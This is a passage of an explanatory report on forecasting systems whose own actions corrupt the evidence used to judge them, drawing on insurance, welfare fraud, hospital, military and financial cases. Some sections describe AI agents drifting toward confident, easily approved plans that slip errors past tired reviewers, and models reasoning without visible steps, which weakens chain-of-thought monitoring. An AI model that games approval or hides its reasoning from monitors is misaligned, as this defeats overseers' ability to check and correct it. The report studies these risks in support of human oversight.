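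The order cites a US Senate investigation from October 2024, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute claims more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. This is the strongest sign that something changed, but UnitedHealth began using naviHealth's reviewers and the program together, so a before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects. Inpatient rehabilitation facilities and long-term acute care hospitals might offer a better comparison, because naviHealth also reviews stays there but UnitedHealth says it does not use nH Predict for them. If denials rose as much there as in nursing facilities, the program would be a less likely cause. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota refused to order documents about policies and practices at those other facilities, because they are not relevant to the contract claims. It also refused the plaintiffs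 access to the program's source code, data and rules. These decisions may be right for the lawsuit, but they make it a poor way to find out what effect the forecasts had.

There is little sign so far that nH Predict was given more authority because its predictions had been accurate. UnitedHealth says that in May 2023 coordinators stopped using it when reviewing requests for care that has not yet begun, so in that respect its role has shrunk. Any wider use might also have been due to savings rather than accuracy. The court ordered the company to produce documents on the savings it projected for post-acute care, including those connected with its 2020 purchase of naviHealth, and these may help to show whether it was.

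The lawsuit will not resolve these questions soon. In February 2025, a judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining claims depend on whether UnitedHealth broke a promise in its insurance documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent all affected members, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

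In August 2026 the plaintiffs and UnitedHealth were arguing over whether the company could add a late defence based on the "filed-rate" doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices filed with a regulator. The Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) explains that one measure of the damages is how much members overpaid for their insurance. A court could award that sum without deciding whether the forecasts shortened anybody's stay.

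### A fraud label with a secret basis

The Dutch government's SyRI (System Risk Indication) combined records from several public bodies to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. It was separate from the childcare-benefit system behind the scandal that brought down the government. The resulting risk reports went to the participating agencies and could also go to the police and prosecutors. The government kept the risk model secret and had no legal duty to tell people that a report about them existed. In February 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to respect for private life, largely because outsiders could not verify how the system worked.

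A label like this can seem accurate because of where investigators look. Suppose 5% of all households have made false claims, and the flags are random. An agency that investigates only 100 flagged households will find about five cases, and the system will have flagged every case the agency knows about. Investigating a random sample of unflagged households would reveal that the flags are worthless. An agency that receives only the label cannot anticipate this, because it cannot inspect the reasons for it.

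The ruling is good evidence that people outside the government could not check SyRI. But secrecy prevented those checks from the start, so SyRI does not show overseers giving up checks because they came to trust a system's record. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) examines how a hidden form of social scoring could emerge when AI agents in a welfare system interact, but its scenario is constructed and adds no evidence about deployed systems.

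### Forecasts that prevent the outcome or barely affect it

Many forecasts do not start a loop. Fybish and Susnjak cite weather prediction as a field where feedback loops are less common, so forecasters can compare their forecasts with the actual weather.

Other forecasts help prevent the outcome they predict, which can make a useful system look bad. Suppose a hospital's model divides 200 patients equally into high and low risk. Without follow-up care, 40 of the high-risk patients and 10 of the low-risk patients return to hospital, and the model's AUC is 0.70. The hospital then gives the high-risk patients follow-up care, and only 15 of them return. Total returns fall from 50 to 25, but the AUC falls to 0.56, close to the 0.50 expected from random guessing. Van Amsterdam and colleagues warn that managers who monitor only the AUC might withdraw a beneficial model in a case like this.

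An outside study found a low AUC for Epic's sepsis tool. The tool may have been poor, as critics concluded, or staff may have prevented some of the cases it predicted. The AUC alone does not show which explanation is right. The evidence became ambiguous, as expected in an opacity loop, but the tool's apparent record got worse, so it lost authority instead of gaining it.

Crime forecasts could also be self-defeating. Ensign and colleagues assume that a patrol finds crimes at a fixed rate, however often officers visit. If patrols deter crime, officers will find less of it on later visits, the district's record will grow more slowly, and the software will send some patrols elsewhere. Whether the forecasts are self-fulfilling or self-defeating then depends on whether patrols discover crime faster than they prevent it, which may differ between drug offences and burglaries.

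### The evidence for each link

The table sorts the evidence from these cases by the four questions.

| Link | Documented | Modelled | Only inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting on the forecast changes the outcome | Some patients with fatal prognoses recovered when doctors delayed withdrawing life support | Cancer patients lose a treatment that was helping them | nH Predict's forecasts shorten nursing stays |
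| The changed outcome enters the record | Deaths after the withdrawal of life support count as deaths that doctors predicted | Patrol discoveries feed the next crime forecast | nH Predict learns from stays that it influenced |
| The record earns the system more authority | Hospitals adopt prognostic models because of their accuracy in validation studies | Not modelled in these studies | Apparent success after deployment leads managers to delegate more decisions |
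| Overseers lose the means of checking | Outsiders could not verify SyRI; withdrawing life support removes the chance to see a recovery | A harmful model's AUC rises after deployment | Growing trust in a system causes overseers to give up independent checks |

No system in this group has documented evidence for all four links. The brain-injury cases come closest, but the forecasters are doctors, and nobody has shown that the resulting deaths led hospitals to rely more on the doctors' prognoses. The third link has the weakest support. Accuracy before deployment clearly helps a model gain authority, but the loop also requires overseers to mistake the effects of a system's own forecasts for new evidence of its skill and hand over more decisions as a result. nH Predict's narrower use since 2023 and the reaction to Epic's sepsis tool are both evidence against that pattern. The evidence still supports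 treating records that a system's own forecasts have influenced as unreliable.

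## Whether people who rely on a system can still overrule it

Several remedies for the opacity loop need a person who can tell when the system is wrong. Weighted estimates work only while staff sometimes disagree with the forecast, an appeal needs an official who can recognise a bad forecast, and the EU's AI Act will require that overseers of high-risk systems can disregard an output. But someone with the authority to overrule a system may not know when to do so. According to an argument from the early 1980s, people lose that knowledge as they rely on automation. Recent trials measured how well doctors and social workers overrule a system now, but not whether they keep that ability.

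### The irony of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes industrial plants and aircraft that run automatically in normal conditions and leave emergencies to a human operator. Designers who think operators are unreliable still leave them the tasks that nobody knew how to automate. Automating the easy parts of the job also takes away the practice that prepares operators for the hard parts.

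An experienced operator can bring a plant to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and swings above and below the target. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has only watched the plant for years may handle it like a novice. The expert takes over when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual, and does so without a feel for what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get that feel.

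Monitoring an automated system is no easier than taking over from it. Studies of vigilance found that even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. An alarm can alert operators to problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge called it "an impossible task" for operators to judge a computer's decisions when the computer was installed because it makes better decisions than they do, since they have no good standard for rejecting one.

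She also observed that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it. If a pipe leaks and the controller opens a valve further, the flow looks normal until the valve is fully open. Similarly, a hospital's readmission figures can stay low because staff act on the forecasts.

In Bainbridge's account, operators lose skill because they lack practice. An opacity loop can also mislead people who practise every day. Suppose a loan officer at the invented lender correctly judges that 5% of a group of borrowers would default at the flat rate, while the model forecasts 10%. The lender charges them a higher rate because of the forecast, and 10% default. The officer concludes that the model was right and she was wrong, so she has a reason to defer to it next time, even though her judgement was sound.

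Bainbridge's paper, an argument built on earlier studies, implies that the damage may take a long time to appear. She reported a concern that automated plants were still relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. A short trial with experienced staff could miss this loss of skill.

### A second loop, through approvals

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, which carry out many steps of a task and ask a person to approve some of them. They summarize the problem as "oversight degrades the overseer". The reviewer has to follow a long, fast stream of plans and actions, and after many requests may give approval without paying much attention. They cite research in which experienced programmers relied on an agent's plan to predict what it would do, and assumed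 that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also cite early evidence that people who write essays with a language model show reduced brain connectivity, although that is a very indirect measure of whether someone can spot a bad decision.

They then describe a loop that runs through the system's training, in which the reviewers' own approvals, rather than the altered outcomes of the lender's loop, corrupt the evidence.

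| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| An agent repeatedly asks its user for approval | Ordinary practice in current products |
| The user tires or loses track, and approves faster | Users' own reports and studies of programmers |
| Developers treat approval as a sign of success | They commonly train models on human feedback and track how often users disapprove; the share that comes from tired users is unknown |
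| Training favours whatever wins easy approval, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim | Indirect: users prefer and trust models that flatter them |
| The smoother output invites even less scrutiny | Indirect: users mistake fluent writing and citations for signs of accuracy |

Mitchell and colleagues call the complete loop "potential" and report no system in which all five steps have occurred. The mechanism doesn't require anyone to intend it. Suppose one plan in ten contains a serious error, whatever its style. Reviewers catch 80% of the errors in detailed plans but only 30% of those in short, confident plans, and they approve everything else. They therefore approve 92% of detailed plans and 97% of short ones. A developer who trains on approvals will favour the short style, even though 7% of short plans are approved with a serious error, compared with 2% of detailed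 ones.

The developer would also see the approval rate rise as the agent switched styles, and could easily mistake this for progress. Bengio and colleagues' consequence-invariant training would rule out approvals as a training signal. Mitchell and colleagues would allow approvals if developers check them against an independent measure of how well people are reviewing.

### Trials with professionals

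Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured it in 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each one alone, they saw the answer from CORA, a system built on a language model, and the sources it cited. They judged whether the sources supported CORA's answer and could then change their own. Over 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

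In 48 decisions, the physicians were right at first and CORA was wrong, and they gave up the right answer in 17. In another 171, they were wrong at first and CORA was right, and they failed to adopt the right answer in 61. They therefore made more errors by ignoring good advice than by accepting bad advice, so a general warning to distrust the system could have made them less accurate.

The physicians needed a way to tell good advice from bad, and the citations sometimes misled them. When CORA was wrong but a physician thought a citation supported it, the physician abandoned a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 without apparent support. The groups are small and based on the physicians' own ratings, so the questions with convincing citations may also have been harder. The difference is still large enough to cast doubt on citations as a safeguard.

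An AI model seldom misled pathologists in the randomised crossover trial in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), mainly because the model was seldom wrong. The pathologists made diagnoses with and without its help. Accuracy was lost after AI assistance in 0.6% of observations, and only 12 observations, or 0.2%, met the strict definition of harm from adopting wrong advice. But the AI gave a wrong answer in only 120 of 5,264 observations, and the 12 harmful cases are 10% of those. The low overall rate is therefore weak evidence of how pathologists would cope with a worse model. An error rate of one in 44 is also close to the situation that worried Bainbridge, in which the monitor has little to notice.

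Social workers in Colorado are the best example of people using a forecast without simply obeying it. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in a large county where teams of about five decide which reports of possible child abuse to investigate. For randomly chosen families, the team could consult a score from 1 to 20 that forecast the child's chance of entering foster care within two years. The trial covered 4,681 children and lasted 17 months.

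Children whose teams had access to the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A broader index of harm, based on six kinds of hospital visit, fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046). The teams investigated about as many families as before, and no more of the high-scoring ones, but they chose better which ones to investigate. Among children with the highest score whom the teams decided not to investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when the teams could not see the score, but only 0.1 above when they could. This improvement is uncertain (p = 0.07), but it suggests that the teams overruled the highest scores mostly in cases where that was safe.

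It is less certain whether the teams also did better than the algorithm would have done alone. State law did not allow a group in which the algorithm made the decisions, so Grimon and Mills estimated its results using assumptions that favoured the algorithm. The teams did slightly better than this estimate, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

Several features of the trial may explain the success. The software used only the family's history and background, while the workers also knew the new allegation, which they heard read aloud before anyone looked up the score. Their training included examples where the score should not decide the outcome, such as a clear allegation of sexual abuse against a family with no history.

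Grimon and Mills also measured outcomes with hospital records rather than foster care placements, which avoided a common mistake in judging such systems. The agency itself helps to bring about the placements that the score forecasts, so a good match between the two would have been weak evidence that the system worked. The trial compared families whose scores the teams saw with families for whom they never saw a score. Workers therefore kept deciding some cases without a score throughout the trial, and their success does not show how they would perform after years of seeing one for every family.

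### Rules that put a person in charge

Many governments allow algorithms in important decisions provided that a person has the final say. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 such laws, guidance documents and other policies. He concluded from research on how people use algorithms that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require. He also argued that the policies do harm by making faulty systems seem acceptable. An agency can adopt a doubtful tool on the grounds that an official will catch its mistakes, and the agency and the vendor can then blame the official for any that get through.

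Spatola (2026) writes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that human review is becoming the default safeguard in new American rules for public-sector AI.

Showing that staff overrule the system would be a weak answer to Green, because the number of overrides doesn't show whether they reduce errors. Suppose a model makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations, ten of them wrong, and a reviewer reverses ten. If six of the reversals correct an error and four create one, the number of errors falls from ten to eight. If the reviewer picks the ten at random, one reversal on average corrects an error and nine create new ones, so errors rise to 18. The override rate is 10% in both cases. To tell them apart, the agency has to know which recommendations were wrong, and an opacity loop hides that information.

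People in the Colorado trial used a forecast well, which contradicts the strongest reading of Green's first claim. The trial is still consistent with his proposal, which would neither ban algorithms nor end human review. Before using an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify in writing why it suits the decision, give evidence that the planned form of review works, and obtain public approval. Wang and colleagues would place a similar burden of proof on developers, but Green's also covers the reviewer. Grimon and Mills provide evidence that review works for one tool, used by teams who know things that the software does not. An agency whose software already has all the information its staff have could not rely on their result.

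### When the reasoning is not on the page

A reviewer who cannot test a forecast against outcomes might still check how the system reached it. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. If a model forecast that 10% of the lender's borrowers would default, its written reasoning might show how many of those defaults it predicted the interest rate would cause, which the default records cannot show.

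This kind of check is becoming less dependable. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. For example, the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. In one mathematics test, according to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. The limit for the models tested earlier was about six minutes.

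General progress seems to be part of the cause. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models which predict text better before any further training also reason better without writing their reasoning down. Later stages of training can increase a model's control over what its written reasoning contains. The researchers call their measures of both abilities imperfect, but expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more intelligent.

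A short, sensible explanation of a forecast may therefore leave out the step that decided the answer. The mathematics test does not show how often this happens in forecasting, and it does not apply to the scoring models that most lenders and hospitals use, which do not write down any reasoning. But it gives us less reason to expect that replacing those models with language models would make forecasts easier to check.

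Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, argue that people can use a system responsibly without understanding how it works, if they have good character, trained judgement and a basic knowledge of what it does. Their argument is philosophical and concentrates on the military. In one of their examples, software wrongly flags an unarmed person as a threat, and a guard can correct it because the video shows that there is no weapon. A loan officer can't check a forecast this way, because next year's defaults haven't happened yet. She can exercise judgement only if she has relevant information that the model lacks, as the Colorado workers did.

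### Supports for reviewers

Mitchell and colleagues list many ways to help reviewers, drawn mostly from research on automation and human psychology. They did not test these methods themselves, and the evidence for the main ones is uneven.

Recording one's own forecast before seeing the machine's is meant to prevent anchoring, the pull of an answer one has already seen. All the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study did this, but they still gave up a correct answer in about a third of the cases where CORA was wrong. The study had no group that saw CORA's answer first, so it is unknown whether the physicians would have done worse without recording their own forecasts first. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark study of medical second opinions, summarises a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues that compared AI as a first opinion with AI as a second opinion. Doctors diagnosed better under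 both arrangements than with conventional resources, but doctors working with the AI did not clearly do better than the AI alone.

Recording a person's own forecast before they see the system's also takes time. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made performance worse, because the operator still made the decisions and checking the computer added to the work. The strongest argument for this practice is that it produces evidence. Chanda and colleagues could count the correct answers that physicians abandoned only because they had the original answers. A lender that kept its officers' first judgements could see how often they deferred to the model, although it would still need loans priced without the forecast to find out whether the officers or the model had been right.

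A system can make its users pause by delaying its answer, asking a question such as "what evidence would change your mind?" or requiring breaks. The half-hour limit on vigilance is a good reason to require breaks, at least for people who watch a quiet display. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that users may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance. If they do, a company that chooses its design by user satisfaction would tend to remove the pauses, much as training on approvals would favour the smoother plans.

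Rotation moves people between tasks, or between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. The Colorado trial did something like the second by accident, because the same pool of workers decided cases with and without the score. Grimon and Mills did not vary the mix of assisted and unassisted cases, so their results cannot show whether mixing them helped.

The oldest proposal is regular practice without the system. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or training them on a simulator if managers did not take that idea seriously. At one plant she knew of, operators got their own practice by switching the process to manual during night shifts when no managers were present. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so operators can only learn general strategies for those.

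Forecasters also need to practise on cases whose outcomes the model did not affect, or the loan officer will learn to distrust her own sound judgement. She could use old loans from the flat-rate period. A permanent holdout would be better still, because if officers made their own forecasts for those loans, the outcomes would test both the model and the officers.

An organisation can check whether any of these supports is working by planting known errors among the items a reviewer checks. Suppose it plants 20, and the reviewer finds 12 of them along with 30 real errors. If the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones, the reviewer is catching 60%, so there were about 50 real errors and 20 got through. This gives managers an estimate of how many errors reviewers miss, which approval and override rates do not provide. Bainbridge warned against a similar idea, artificially raising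 the computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting the computer. Telling reviewers about the planted errors and removing them before anyone acts on them might reduce that problem. The method measures only how well reviewers find the kinds of errors that someone already knows how to plant.

Bainbridge thought that the systems that seldom need human intervention may require the most spending on training. Their managers are also the least likely to see the need for it, because the systems' record looks good. For failures that unfold within seconds, too fast for a trained person to respond, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever the cost. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the process.

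## Whether the loop could lead to a catastrophe

Most of the harm described so far falls on a few borrowers, patients or suspects at a time, but an opacity loop could also cause a catastrophe in two ways. Software could act on a false forecast too quickly for anyone to check it, or people could hand so many decisions to software over many years that they could no longer take them back. The fast route has partial precedents in finance and the Cold War, while the case for the slow one rests mainly on argument.

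### Acting before anyone can check

Armed forces already use systems that act faster than a person could. White (2026), deputy director of the Center for Strategic Leadership at the US Army War College, sees them as part of a wider change in how militaries make decisions. For two generations, American officers have learned strategist John Boyd's "OODA loop", in which they observe, orient, decide, act, and begin again with the result. White argues that sensors and software are merging these steps until only prediction and action remain. A "predict-act" system forecasts an outcome, attaches a confidence score and acts automatically if the score passes a preset threshold, so the commander decides only where to set the conditions.

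White's examples of systems in use include Phalanx and Iron Dome, which predict the path of an incoming weapon and fire at it. They carry little risk of an opacity loop, because radar can track the weapon independently of any decision to shoot. The risk is greater when software forecasts an enemy's decisions and acts first to prevent an attack. If no attack follows, nobody can tell whether one was coming, as with the two fraud alarms.

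White describes how such a system could start a war between nuclear powers:

1. A sensor fault, or false data planted by an enemy, leads one side's software to forecast an attack with high confidence.
2. The score passes the threshold, and the software takes pre-emptive action.
3. The other side's software reacts to that action with its own pre-emptive response.
4. The two sides are fighting before their leaders know that there is a crisis.

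Afterwards, the first side's logs would show that it forecast an attack and that an attack followed.

The speed and outcome depend on how strongly each side reacts to the other. Suppose each side forecasts a 10% chance of attack when its opponent is calm, and adds k percentage points for every point in the opponent's forecast, because a worried opponent visibly moves its forces. If k is 0.5, both forecasts settle at 20%. If k is 0.9, they climb towards 100% and pass a threshold of 80% after 15 rounds, although neither side planned to attack. Leaders would have about two weeks to notice if each round took a day, but only 15 seconds if each took a second.

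White wants automatic "circuit-breakers", filters that warn of deception, and defaults that favour defensive action or standby when the software is uncertain. Commanders would demand near-certainty in an ambiguous crisis but accept less certainty when defending against fast weapons. Specialist teams would try to fool their own side's systems. In random audits, staff would have to reconstruct by hand the reasoning behind a machine's plan.

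Restraint as the default is the most promising of these because it can break the chain at the second step even when the forecast is wrong. A high threshold gives less protection than it seems to. A score of 99.9% means little unless the software is calibrated, and there are too few surprise attacks to check that. If software assesses the danger once a day and wrongly reports near-certainty on one day in 1,000, it will raise about 11 false alarms in 30 years, possibly without any real attack for comparison. If two opposing sides both use such software, the chain could start on about 22 occasions in that time.

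Readers of the essay disputed its account of human judgement. One objected that Boyd's mature model treats orientation as the continuous process by which people build a picture of the situation and discard it when it stops working, not as a step that software could merge with observation. White also compares automated recognition to the work of the psychologist Gary Klein, who found that experienced leaders recognise a pattern and act without comparing options. The same reader replied that Klein's experts also notice what is missing, imagine how a plan could fail and form a causal explanation, while software that classifies patterns may do none of these.

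The reader's other, more serious objection is that safeguards that only manage the output don't change the choices behind it. A confidence score reflects training data, labels and assumptions about the enemy that people chose months or years earlier. If developers trained the software on the assumption that a certain troop movement means an attack, it may report high confidence in an attack whenever it detects that movement. The reader therefore proposed deliberate pauses in which staff ask what single indicator would most change their assessment.

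Such a pause needs a person who can still intervene. In Wood and Rebera's example, a guard can correct a false alert, but they point out that the guard may lose that chance if the same software controls a weapon. If the weapon is out of its operator's communication range, it may be impossible to stop.

### The Flash Crash

White cites the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when US markets lost roughly a trillion dollars in value within minutes, as a precedent for this chain. He attributes the crash to competing high-frequency trading algorithms, which buy and sell within fractions of a second, but the official investigation found a more complicated cause.

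US regulators traced the trigger to a trader who was selling 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) to protect an existing investment. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the trader used an algorithm that set its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High volume usually means there are plenty of buyers. But that afternoon, high-frequency traders were buying contracts and quickly reselling them to one another, which raised the volume without adding buyers who wanted to keep them. If this trading doubled the volume from 20,000 contracts a minute to 40,000, the algorithm would raise its sales from 1,800 to 3,600.

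FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* summarises the official timeline. Between 2:41 and 2:44 pm, E-Mini futures fell by about 3%. Other traders bought the cheaper futures and sold shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard stopped trading in the futures for five seconds, and prices then began to recover.

The crash resembles an opacity loop in one respect, because the sales provoked trading that helped to raise the figure controlling the next sales. But the algorithm was following a selling rule rather than forecasting a fall, and nobody took the crash as proof of its skill. The evidence also survived, and *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, a page kept by the US futures regulator, the CFTC, dates the joint findings to 30 September. The crash had taken minutes, and the findings came nearly five months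 later.

*The Flash Crash*, a set of slides based on detailed trading records, concludes that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash. They behaved much as they had on the previous three days, although their selling seems to have deepened the fall. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a CFTC commissioner, also finds no single culprit. Bad economic news from Europe had unsettled the markets all day, and sellers were already struggling to find buyers. The crash therefore supports White's point about speed better than his account of the cause.

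After the crash, the US securities regulator, the SEC, worked with the exchanges on a circuit breaker, a rule that would pause trading in a share once its price had moved too far. A circuit breaker depends on the exchange's authority to stop buyers and sellers at once, and prices can recover afterwards. No one has that authority over two hostile armies. Each would have to stop without knowing whether the other had, and neither could undo a strike.

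### The Soviet search for signs of a nuclear attack

Project RYAN, named after the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack", was a Soviet effort to forecast such an attack, as White's software would have to do. The KGB, the Soviet security service, ran a computer model and a worldwide reporting network. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret American review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that was declassified in 2015, describes both.

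The model calculated a score for Soviet strength from 40,000 weighted pieces of data, with the United States fixed at 100. Its experts thought the Soviet Union was safe from a first strike at 60 and in serious danger below 40. By 1984 the score was 45. One purpose of the model was to show when the Soviet Union had become weak enough that a pre-emptive Soviet attack might be justified. The board suspected that the numbers appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers.

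The reporting network had a different weakness. In February 1983, Moscow told its London office and others to report on signs of an attack every two weeks, even if they had nothing new. None of the political officers in London who worked on RYAN believed that an attack was imminent. But as Schaefer, Jones and Fischer recount in *Forecasting Nuclear War*, officers had to report alarming information that they doubted, and Moscow became alarmed and demanded more. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, called this a "vicious circle".

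In this part of RYAN, as in Captain Deployment's precinct, acting on the forecast changed the record but not the events being forecast. Moscow's fear affected what its officers reported, not what NATO was planning. The KGB and its East German partners eventually listed 292 warning signs, including full car parks at government buildings and the mass slaughter of cattle. They based some of these on how their own side would prepare for war. They also knew that NATO had procedures for detecting a Soviet attack, but decided that the same procedures could be used to launch a NATO attack. The reader's objection to White applies here too, because people had built their fears into the forecast before any data arrived.

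But RYAN did not gain authority by appearing accurate. There was no attack for it to predict, and the 300 posts the KGB created for it in 1984 reflected KGB leaders' priorities rather than RYAN's record. Schaefer and colleagues also found that East German and Soviet officials worried about false alarms but apparently never decided how many warning signs would amount to a forecast of war.

In November 1983, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. Historians disagree about how dangerous this was. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board concluded that some Soviet leaders genuinely feared a first strike and that the United States may have put relations on a "hair trigger". The National Security Archive (2018), a research group that publishes declassified documents, also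 rejects the view that there was no real crisis.

Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, argues from East European and Soviet records that no one in power considered a pre-emptive strike. A month before the exercise, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told East German officials that the central decisions about RYAN had not yet been made. The Soviet bloc also had better evidence. A spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war, and Soviet officers who monitored NATO's nuclear communications believed they would recognise a real order to release weapons.

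Miles has the stronger case on RYAN's role in the crisis. The board itself found no link between the computer model and any military plan, and its evidence came largely from Western sources. But the KGB's archives remain mostly closed, so his account could still change. His account is also consistent with officers in London being under pressure to exaggerate, although much of the evidence for that pressure comes from Gordievsky.

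The board credited the American officers in charge of Able Archer with lowering the risk by doing nothing when they saw signs that Soviet forces were on unusual alert. This corresponds to a low k in the two-sided example. The officers acted on instinct because nobody had told them what such an alert might mean. The designers of a predict-act system would have to foresee that situation and write the restraint into the system's rules.

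### Authority handed over step by step

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without a sudden takeover, even if no AI system ever sought power. It starts from the claim that economies and governments serve people fairly well because they depend on them. People can steer these institutions deliberately by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but their influence comes mainly from their work, because firms need workers and wages let workers buy what firms sell. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP.

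If AI replaced most human work, people would have less influence. A government funded by taxes on AI companies' profits would have less reason to represent its citizens. The companies could also use their growing wealth to shape laws and public opinion in favour of more automation. Kulveit and colleagues think people might notice this and still be unable to stop it, because a firm that required human review would lose business to firms that did not.

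They also describe how expecting automation could bring it about. If people believe that AI will take over an occupation, fewer of them train for it, and employers then need the AI. Rising GDP could hide people's loss of influence, much as the lender's forecast error stayed at zero while defaults quadrupled. In the extreme case, AI systems would outbid people for land and energy until many could not afford necessities.

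This process could happen without an opacity loop. Managers might delegate to software because their competitors do, even if they know exactly how often it is wrong. But the two could reinforce each other. The least documented step in the loop is that a system gains authority because its record appears good, and competition could give it that authority whatever its record. The loop, in turn, would remove the skilled staff and comparison cases that people would need to resume making the decisions themselves.

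*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this scenario and a similar one by Kasirzadeh, points out that such accounts assume AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. If progress stalled while firms still needed people for some essential tasks, those people would keep their bargaining power. There is also some reassurance in the fact that labour's share of US income has stayed near 60% for over a century despite repeated waves of automation. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people the more complex ones, whereas AI may eventually do nearly all mental work better than people. We cannot tell from the historical record whether they are right, because no earlier technology could do this.

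The argument is strongest in explaining why people might delegate more than they would like. It is weaker on the final step to catastrophe, which requires governments to remain unable or unwilling to redistribute wealth or take back decisions even as people lose the means to live.

People could slowly lose control to AI by handing over many separate tasks, even if they never intend to let it govern society. Separating tasks, such as driving a car, from governing is reasonable for any single decision, but the tasks can add up. A city council might let software forecast which roads need repair, then allocate the repair budget, and later allocate other departments' budgets. The council would never have voted to be governed by software, but each step could look sensible given the results of the last.

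### What could stop it, and when that would fail

Leaders who receive a false forecast usually have other information to weigh against it. Soviet leaders had their spy and their radio monitoring as well as RYAN. Yuri Andropov, the project's main sponsor, privately said in 1981 that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one. Rival forecasters give much less protection if they share a source of error. Suppose three systems each raise a false alarm on one day in 1,000, and a military responds only when all three agree. If their errors are independent, all three will raise a false alarm on the same day about once every 2.7 million years, but if they all rely on a satellite that sends false data on one day in 10,000, this will happen about once every 27 years.

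Visible failures also prompt reform. Regulators were working on new trading pauses within weeks of the Flash Crash. But people will not learn from a failure they mistake for a success. If the victim of a pre-emptive strike retaliates, for example, the retaliation appears to confirm the forecast. A gradual loss of influence may have no single event that would prompt an inquiry, and a nuclear war might leave nobody to conduct one.

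Forecasts also need some physical means of taking effect. Soviet missile crews needed special codes from the top leadership, and probably no more than three politicians could authorise a launch. Time pressure can erode such limits. Soviet planners calculated that new American missiles in West Germany would cut their warning time to about eight minutes. Marshal Ogarkov, the head of the Soviet general staff, publicly questioned whether ageing leaders could decide in time, and the board thought he may have been hinting that generals should receive some launch authority in advance. In White's predict-act systems, commanders give software that kind of advance authority. The slow route also has physical limits, because until machines can run farms, ports and power stations, the people who run them can refuse to cooperate.

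Finally, people can switch a system off, as an exchange does when it halts trading. They are less likely to do so when stopping would put them at a disadvantage. A warship's crew cannot safely turn off its defences during a missile attack, and a company may not survive a return to slower human decisions if its rivals stay automated. Staff may also have forgotten how to work without the system. Even a system with little practical value can be hard to end. In September 1987, a RYAN report on signs of a sudden nuclear missile attack included news about the elimination of nuclear missiles, yet the monthly reports continued until at least April 1989.
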